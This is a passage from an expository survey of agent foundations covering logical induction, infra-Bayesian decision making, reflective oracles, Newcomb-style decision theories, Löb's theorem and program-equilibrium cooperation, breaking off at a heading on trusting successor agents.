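Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices, so a price of 50 cents expresses 50% confidence in the sentence. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

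A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders each day to profit from bad prices. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the day number. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than five dollars, and afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. We calculate these gains and losses by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far do not rule out. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a *logical inductor*.

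Valuing shares in this way matters for sentences that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proof would be pricing provability. In that market, such a sentence and its negation would both be worthless, whereas under this valuation their prices tend to add up to one dollar. Suppose that "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ can ever be settled. If a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, she spends five dollars on shares worth at least ten dollars in every case the proof leaves open.

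One more restriction on traders deals with self-reference. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents the share is worth a dollar and everyone should buy, while at 50 cents it is worth nothing and everyone should sell. No price would satisfy traders who switch abruptly from buying to selling. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with the price, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which she sells, there is always a price at which she does neither. Their algorithm relies on this to set prices. It merges the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and looks for prices that leave this large trader with nothing to gain.

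### Distant digits of pi

Let the nth sentence be "the digit of pi at position A(n) is a 7", where A is the Ackermann function. These sentences are easy to write down, but A grows so fast that calculating the digits soon becomes infeasible. What should the price of the nth sentence be on day n?

Suppose the price keeps coming back to 15 cents. A trader who sells one share each time pays out a dollar on about one sentence in ten, so she gains five cents per sentence on average. She keeps her risk bounded by starting small and waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. If the price stays at 8 cents, she buys instead and gains two cents on average. Either way she would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to 10 cents, and it moves to zero or one dollar only much later, when the digit becomes known.

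The theorem requires that the digits look random to anyone with the traders' resources, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions at which 7 appears more often than one time in ten. Nobody has proved this about pi, though few people doubt it.

When there is a pattern, the prices reflect it before the proofs are found. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run and always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. After some point, a logical inductor will be nearly certain on day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

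"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. Its criterion was designed to deliver two of them, that a computer can calculate the reasoner's beliefs and that nobody can easily exploit them. Ten more followed from it, including a limited trust in one's own future beliefs. This is the best reason to think that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning, since much of the support for ordinary probability theory also comes from the many good properties that follow from refusing to be exploited.

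Logical induction has severe limits, however. Its guarantees all concern the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. It therefore guarantees nothing to an agent that has to make one important decision on day 23. The known bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm impractical. A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions, including which question to think about. And it is unclear how well it handles *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output, which an agent seems to need when it compares its own options.

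### Choosing when no hypothesis is true

Logical induction doesn't help when the actual world is missing from the agent's list. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel address that problem with *infra-Bayesianism*, which they began publishing on in 2020. It is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, which the survey page *Theory* describes as aiming for a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs we want.

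In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The reasoner with the coin could adopt the hypothesis that the chance of heads on each toss is between 30% and 70%. The fair coin fits this hypothesis, and so does a coin whose bias changes from toss to toss within that range. Such a hypothesis can be true of a world too complicated for the agent to describe, because it leaves most of that world unspecified.

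The agent has no probabilities for averaging over the members of a set, so it judges each action by its worst case, the lowest expected utility the action has anywhere in the set. It then takes the action for which this value is highest.

In the delivery van example, arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late 6 and getting stuck in a flood 0. Suppose the makers know only that the short road floods with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The short road is then worth between 4 and 9 on average, and the long road is always worth 6. An infra-Bayesian van compares the worst cases, 4 for the short road and 6 for the long road, and takes the long road. A Bayesian van needs a single probability of a flood. If it treats every probability in the range as equally likely, that probability is 0.35, so the short road is worth 6.5 on average and the van takes it.

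Learning needs some care, because worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway. Suppose a light turns green or red with equal probability. The agent gets a fixed payment if it is green and chooses A or B if it is red. The agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in.

| | Green | Red, then A | Red, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| World 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

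Before the light comes on, a plan to choose A is worth 5 in world 1 and 3 in world 2, so its worst case is 3. A plan to choose B is worth 6 in world 1 and 1.5 in world 2, so its worst case is 1.5. The agent therefore plans to choose A. If the light then turns red and the agent ignores the green case, A has a worst case of 0 and B has a worst case of 2, so the agent switches to B.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. It stores an extra number with each distribution in the set, the value the agent would have received from the possibilities that the observation ruled out. For world 1 that number is 5, half of the 10 for green, and for world 2 it is zero. With these numbers added back, A again has a worst case of 3 and B has a worst case of 1.5, so the agent keeps to its plan.

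### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

People often object that an agent like this will be far too cautious. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the first working implementation, and one of its tests illustrates the objection. An agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities each round. The agent picks the second machine, which guarantees it 0.4 on average, and keeps picking it even if the first machine pays better round after round. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because the better payouts might be a trap, but in most settings it would just waste money.

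Defenders reply that the agent considers only the worst case within the set, which needn't contain every imaginable disaster. An agent can also hold several sets and give them ordinary probabilities, so that it is pessimistic only about what it has no basis for estimating. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that recommend one action in each situation and guarantee a minimum payoff for it, while leaving open what the other actions would do. An agent with a high guarantee has no reason to be timid. Such agents can also learn, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose results are known only up to a set, with limits on how much it can lose while it learns.

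This reply is right but incomplete, because somebody still has to choose the set. If the van's makers had put the chance of a flood between 0.1 and 0.35, the worst case for the short road would have been 6.5 and the van would have taken it. The decision depends on whether the top of the range is above 0.4, and the makers may have no better grounds for choosing that upper limit than a Bayesian has for choosing a prior.

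A second experiment by Aryal and colleagues measures how much an agent loses by being cautious. One of two slot machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the agent also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on the better machine. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats the safe and risky worlds as two members of a set. The table gives the median *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the world.

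| Worlds and Bayesian prior | Bayesian | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky, prior correct | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% risky, prior correct | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the safe worlds, the cautious agent loses as much as it would by playing the worse machine 99 times. In the risky worlds, it saves 600 compared with a Bayesian whose prior is wildly wrong, but nothing compared with a well-informed one.

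The experiment doesn't test the problem that infra-Bayesianism was meant to solve, though, because both agents had the true world among their hypotheses. The Bayesian agent lost because it gave that world too little weight. The implementation also handles only a few hypotheses, and only decisions that don't affect later ones, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. So for now, the case for infra-Bayesianism in worlds too large to describe rests on the theory.

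### Agents that model each other

The failure of realisability is especially awkward when the world contains other agents reasoning about this one. Suppose two players play a game repeatedly, each forming beliefs about the other's strategy and playing the best reply to those beliefs. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives some probability to what the other actually does, a condition called a *grain of truth*, the players learn to predict each other and approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

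Such priors are hard to find. We need a class of strategies that contains a player's best reply when the player is uncertain which strategy in the class the other will use. The computable strategies don't meet this condition, because the best reply to a mixture of all of them is not computable. If the players try to simulate each other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes.

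A small class of strategies can contain the best responses to its own members. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting at round ten does best to start at round nine, which is another strategy in the class. But this example covers only one game, which the players must already know.

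*Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, give a much larger class. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can query. A query tests whether a given program would print a given symbol with probability above p, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, its answer may be random.

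Random answers save the oracle from paradox. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will print "a" with probability above one half, then print "b" if the answer is yes and "a" if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print "a", so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always print "a", so the answer would again be wrong. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints "a" with probability exactly one half, the point at which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

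Players who share an oracle can ask it about each other without simulating each other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to build a class of environments that contains other, equally powerful Bayesian agents. They concentrated on players who don't know the game. According to Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper did not quite state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

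The 2025 paper does so. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds even when the equilibrium requires random play, although the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require randomising. If the players don't know the game, they use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. The probability that a player is within a given margin of the best reply then tends to one in any game a computer could run.

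An ordinary computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle by producing a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, though it can't compute how close any guess is. Wyeth and Hutter therefore regard the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle as an underrated approach to embeddedness. This version is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it avoids the first of AIXI's failures, and it is easier to approximate than anyone has shown AIXI to be. The 2025 paper also uses reflective oracles to build a relative of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them and has consistent beliefs about itself.

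One drawback is that every player must consult the same oracle. More than one such oracle exists, and the theory doesn't explain how agents that developed separately would come to share one. The players also have unlimited computing power, so a faster processor would be worth nothing to them. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

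### What remains open

When an agent is inside its world, its thinking happens there too, and takes time and energy that the agent could have used for something else. None of these theories includes an agent that decides how long to think, acts on the result and learns from a world it can't fully describe. Logical inductors come closest to treating thought as limited, but they don't act. Infra-Bayesian agents and the players with oracles do act, but someone has to supply the sets for the first and the oracle for the second.

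AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes two questions that address parts of this gap. The institute knows of no earlier work on either. The first is whether a prior can favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI's does, and still let an agent find the best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. Proofs about such an agent might apply to systems that people can run. The second concerns agents that can call on a separate computation while they reason, as current AI systems do when they run code or consult another model. The institute wants a procedure by which the agent learns what that computation does from few queries, with a proven limit on how badly it can go wrong.

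## How an agent should choose when its choice can be predicted

Players who share a reflective oracle can learn about each other's strategies before anyone moves. Philosophers have argued for decades about a simpler case, *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains 1,000 dollars. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put 1,000,000 dollars in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The predictor has now left, and the agent can no longer affect what is in box B.

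An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* treats each action as evidence about the rest of the world and picks the one she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it is full, so this option has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. She therefore takes only box B and usually gets the million dollars.

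An agent who follows *causal decision theory* counts only what her action would cause. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Her action can't change p, so taking only box B is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever p is. She therefore takes both. The predictor almost certainly predicted this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with 1,000 dollars.

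Newcomb's problem makes causal decision theory look bad, and the smoking lesion problem does the same for evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. If she follows evidential decision theory, she refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining does nothing for her health. If she follows causal decision theory, she smokes. Some defenders of evidential decision theory answer that she can already feel her craving, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Agents that follow versions of the theory built on this idea do smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

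### Choosing the output of a procedure

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The paper uses the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7,336 on one display can infer what the other shows, because both depend on the same sum. A good predictor is like the second calculator because she has a model of how the agent decides, while a lesion computes nothing about the agent's decision.

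In *functional decision theory* (FDT), the agent therefore treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output would have the best results wherever something depends on that function. The three theories differ only in the supposition under which the agent calculates her expected utility:

- evidential: E[utility | action = a]
- causal: E[utility | do(action = a)]
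- functional: E[utility | do(output of my decision function = a)]

The operation do(x), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting x directly, recalculating everything that depends on x and leaving everything else unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, setting the function's output changes both the action and the prediction, so the FDT agent compares 990,000 with 11,000 and takes one box. In the smoking problem, setting the output changes the action but not the lesion, so the agent smokes.

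In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay 1,000 dollars once they reach the city. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under both older theories, she should keep the money. The driver can tell that she would keep it, and leaves her behind. If dying is as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars, an agent who would pay loses the equivalent of about 11,000 dollars on average, compared with 990,000 for one who wouldn't.

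| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | refrains | refuses to pay |
| Causal | both boxes | smokes | refuses to pay |
| Functional | one box | smokes | pays |

### Paying after the coin has landed

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes a different approach. The agent uses her prior to choose a policy, meaning an action for everything she might observe. She then does whatever her earlier self would have committed to. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses policies, and the two theories agree on the problems described here.

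In *Counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, she gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent knows that it will never get the 10,000 dollars and that it will only lose 100 by paying. A causal or evidential agent refuses, while an updateless agent pays.

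Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game that needs no mysterious predictor. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs 25 cents, so she does better to hide her low cards too.

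The theory has difficulty when the coin toss is replaced by a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi, with even as heads and odd as tails. An agent who works out that the digit is odd has learned that it could never have been even. To pay, she has to act from her earlier ignorance of the digit, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do this. Logical induction assigns probabilities to such claims, but it doesn't determine which stage of ignorance the agent should act from. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem *logical updatelessness*. They also note that an updateless agent's earlier self must foresee every situation she might face, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

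### Löb's theorem

These theories all require the agent to consider an action that she might not take. This is difficult even when there is no predictor and the right choice is obvious, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in answer to a question from Leon Henkin. Henkin had asked whether a sentence meaning "this sentence is provable" is in fact provable.

*Löb's theorem* applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. It states that if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. An article in the magazine Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P. Yet the system can prove this statement only when it can prove P itself. Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable because the statement is trivial when P is that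 sentence.

The proof uses a sentence S, defined as "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, and from these two results it can prove P. Since P is provable, P is true by assumption. The system has therefore proved that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. It can then prove that S is provable, and P follows.

### The five-and-ten problem

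An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and the rules of its small universe, which give it the value of the bill it takes. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This seems safe, because we don't expect such a proof to exist.

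Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof, and since 5 is larger than 0, it takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
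4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. P is true, but only because the agent acts on it, and the second half of P doesn't show what the 10 would have been worth. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, because it reaches the bad result by thinking for long enough.

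The example is slightly unfair because the agent takes the 10 only if it finds no proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and act on the first one it found. It would take the 10 in this universe. But if we rewrite the universe to have the same payoffs and be harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first and takes the 5 again.

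Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that nobody can explain how people compare options sensibly, even in a case where everything about the world is known, though they don't expect real machines to pass up ten-dollar bills. Using probability instead of logic doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the 10 gives that action a probability of zero, so the expected payoff given that action is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

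### Attempts at a repair

An agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour does not necessarily solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that 95%. A little uncertainty can also make the comparison between actions well defined without making it reasonable. Suppose a robot nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then predicts that turning right would go badly, because it would be damaged if it did so. It can keep turning left for this reason without learning anything about the road on the right.

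Another approach is to make the agent occasionally try every action, at moments it can't predict, so that its expectations come from experience. This helps in many cases, but an unpredictable action can have different results from a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose employer can read her source code. A single random theft might not hurt her, because the employer can't foresee it or doesn't think it worth punishing. But if she concludes that stealing is worthwhile and adopts it as a policy, nobody will hire her.

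Agents that use a logical inductor for their beliefs have similar problems. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader rich enough to set the market's expectations about an action. If the trader bets that the action would turn out badly, the agent avoids the action, so the bet is never tested. The trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

Garrabrant also conjectured that proof length might separate the real consequences of a supposition from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which one action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) is consistent and 0 if it is inconsistent, while any other action yields 5. In this example, a statement passes the proposed test without being a real consequence of the supposition.

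All of these attempts lack a theory of logical counterfactuals, which is an account of what would follow if an agent's own program had a different output. The usual philosophical accounts of "what if", such as Stalnaker's and Lewis's, don't provide one because they make every conditional that starts from an impossibility true. If the agent's program in fact takes the $5, it is logically impossible for that program to take the $10, so by these accounts taking the $10 would have earned the agent both $10 and nothing.

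*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) presents a system in which such conditionals can be false. It separates suppositions that break the laws of logic from those that only contradict the nature of things, such as gold having 50 protons instead of 79. We can still reason classically about the gold and conclude that it would still be a metal. For logically impossible worlds, though, the system allows any assignment of true and false to sentences. The supposition that a program outputs something other than what arithmetic implies seems to describe such a world. The logic therefore allows "taking the 10 would have earned 10" to be true and "taking the 10 would have earned 0" to be false, but it doesn't give an agent a way to work out which is true.

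To use FDT's formula, the agent must know what else would change if her decision function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't say how she would find out. They assume that she starts with a correct diagram of these dependencies, and call the question of how to learn one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem can prove what it will do.

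### Programs that read each other

Löb's theorem can also help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before moving.

Economists already knew of one program that cooperates safely. It cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own, so it defects even against the same program written in another notation. Simulating the opponent is more flexible, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

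*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms it uses in its proofs are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots always cooperate with each other, though it may seem that they could just as well both defect, each waiting for a proof about the other.

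1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, A and B are each provable, so both are true.
3. The system has now proved "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough logic for the argument. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to look for that proof in a slightly stronger system, which assumes that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, it is impossible to prove that FairBot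 would defect against the defector, because a false proof that the defector cooperates can't be ruled out. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

This mathematics is settled. Barasz and colleagues also checked their results with a computer program. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time and memory, so the cooperation doesn't depend on endless proof searches. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot and the same argument in research on agents whose policies depend on reading each other's policies.

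However, the result is narrower than a theory of choice. FairBot follows a rule that someone outside the game chose for it. It never compares the outcomes of cooperating and defecting, so it avoids logical counterfactuals. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a way to define the best such program, but found obstacles to every natural definition they tried.

### The philosophers' objections

FDT has more support on LessWrong than in philosophy departments. Schwarz explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. Some of his objections concern what counts as rational. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you, and a single payment of one dollar would keep it hidden. Under FDT, you should refuse, because someone who refuses is less likely to be blackmailed.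 Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't change that by refusing.

William MacAskill gives a starker case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The right one costs 100 dollars. The left one is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She is long dead, and nobody will ever predict you again. Under FDT, you should take the left box, because if your decision procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in the box. MacAskill holds that any plausible theory must recommend the better option when you know for certain what each will bring.

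Defenders reply that we should judge the choice in advance. Someone who would take the left box saves 100 dollars in nearly every case, at a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning. If she valued her life at 10 billion dollars, that risk would cost her far less than a cent. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. Almost everyone agrees that it would be better to bind yourself beforehand to refuse blackmail. FDT can be read as a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to bind yourself to do, which doesn't require claiming that choosing the bomb is rational at that moment.

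This seems right about the bomb and the blackmail, where nobody disputes the arithmetic. People disagree about whether to judge a single act or the disposition behind it, and a proof can't settle that. The question matters less to someone designing an agent, because a causal decision theorist who expects to meet predictors would also build or become an agent that keeps such commitments. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might choose a different rule from the one he considers rational, but he would rather build a causal agent that cares about other people and has some pride. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin and refuse blackmail because of what it wants.

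Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT agents end up with more utility. This is harder to assess, because someone could reward every agent that uses causal decision theory and punish the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that only *fair* problems count, where the outcome depends on what the agent does, not how it decides. But they have no exact definition of fairness. For example, a problem could punish every agent that acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The outcome would depend only on actions, but the problem would obviously be aimed at FDT agents.

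In one of Schwarz's cases, which doesn't involve punishment, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them and be miserable. A reader commenting on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this conclusion and argues that a simple expected-value calculation shows that winning agents have the children.

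Other objections concern definitions that FDT lacks, and no view about rationality answers them. Most ways of predicting people don't involve running their decision procedure. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. On the natural reading, FDT then treats the link as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, although the case for taking one box seemed not to depend on the predictor's method. There may also be no fact about which procedure a physical system is running. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". FDT depends on whether the functions are the same, and nothing in the machine determines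 what the sign means.

Schwarz also objects to how the theory uses probabilities. An agent who supposes that her decision function has a different output must presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the function does not have that output, so her beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by James Joyce to show that their theory is a proper form of expected utility, and Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies to such beliefs.

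### The advantage of committing first

Even if commitments help an agent facing a predictor, they cause trouble when several agents can make them. Suppose Ann and Ben must divide 10 dollars. Each names a share, and if the shares add up to more than 10, neither gets anything. If Ann commits to demanding 9 and Ben can predict this, his best reply is to ask for 1. But Ben has the same reason to commit to 9 before he considers what Ann will do. If both commit to 9, both get nothing. This is sometimes called a *commitment race*. The better predictor can end up worse off because it foresees the other's demand and gives way.

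Blackmail has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that, once started, will publish a secret unless the victim pays 1,000 dollars. Publication would cost the victim 1,000,000 dollars. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. An FDT agent refuses as long as the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment less than one time in a thousand, because refusing then costs less than 1,000 dollars on average. But if the blackmailer has committed to starting the program whatever she predicts, refusing can't prevent her from starting it, so the FDT agent pays. That gives the blackmailer a reason to make this commitment, and it gives the victim a reason to commit beforehand to refusing even then.

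Under updateless decision theory, each agent should act as its earlier self would have committed to act, but the theory doesn't specify how early. An agent that commits very early knows little about the other agents and may bind itself to something disastrous, while one that waits may find that the others have already committed. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* advises readers to make the general commitment as soon as possible, but its main examples have only one predictor, whose rule never changes. FairBot and PrudentBot escape the race to commit first because mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome for both sides to aim at. When two players divide 10 dollars, by contrast, many splits are acceptable and each player prefers a different one.

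### Working without logical counterfactuals

Some researchers have tried to get good behaviour from the older theories instead. One idea is that an agent facing a predictor might herself be the simulation the predictor is running. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks this is 50% likely, and cares about what the real agent receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put 1,000,000 dollars in box B. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her 1,000 dollars. Purely causal reasoning then favours taking one box, with an average gain of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

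*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether an agent could always reach the policy that is best in advance by adjusting her beliefs about where she is. Its positive results assume that the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The paper also proves that, without this assumption, there is a problem in which no reasonable set of such beliefs works. Beliefs are reasonable in this sense if they give some probability to being each exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in situations that can't arise.

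*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes an evidential approach. Its agents predict their own actions together with everything else, and choose the action that is best conditional on their taking it. This lets them cooperate where causal agents can't, because an agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents will cooperate. According to the paper, the approach is also practical, because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily be made to represent causal interventions. Such an agent doesn't need to know what would follow from a mathematical impossibility, but it still has to avoid becoming certain of its own action, and the smoking problem remains an objection to it.

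The older dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is also unresolved. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still treats them as the two leading schools, and criticizes decision theorists for using causal diagrams as informal aids instead of exact mathematical objects. It proposes writing every problem as a set of structural equations, each giving one variable as a function of its causes. This would at least force both sides to state what they are holding fixed. But nobody yet knows how to derive these equations for an agent whose decision function also appears elsewhere in the world.

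## How an agent can trust its successors and accept correction

An updateless agent does what its earlier self would have committed it to do. If that earlier self can also rewrite its own program or build another agent, it decides what kind of agent will act later, so it needs a way to judge the candidates.

An agent has to base its trust in a more capable successor on general facts about how the successor decides, because it can't check the successor's actions one by one. Suppose a chess program designs a stronger one. If the old program could work out every move the new one would make, it could play those moves itself, and the new program would be no stronger. The old program can still have good reason to expect the new one to win, just as engineers have trusted chess computers that could easily beat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Vingean principle* requires a theory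 of trust to allow for successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

### The Löbian obstacle

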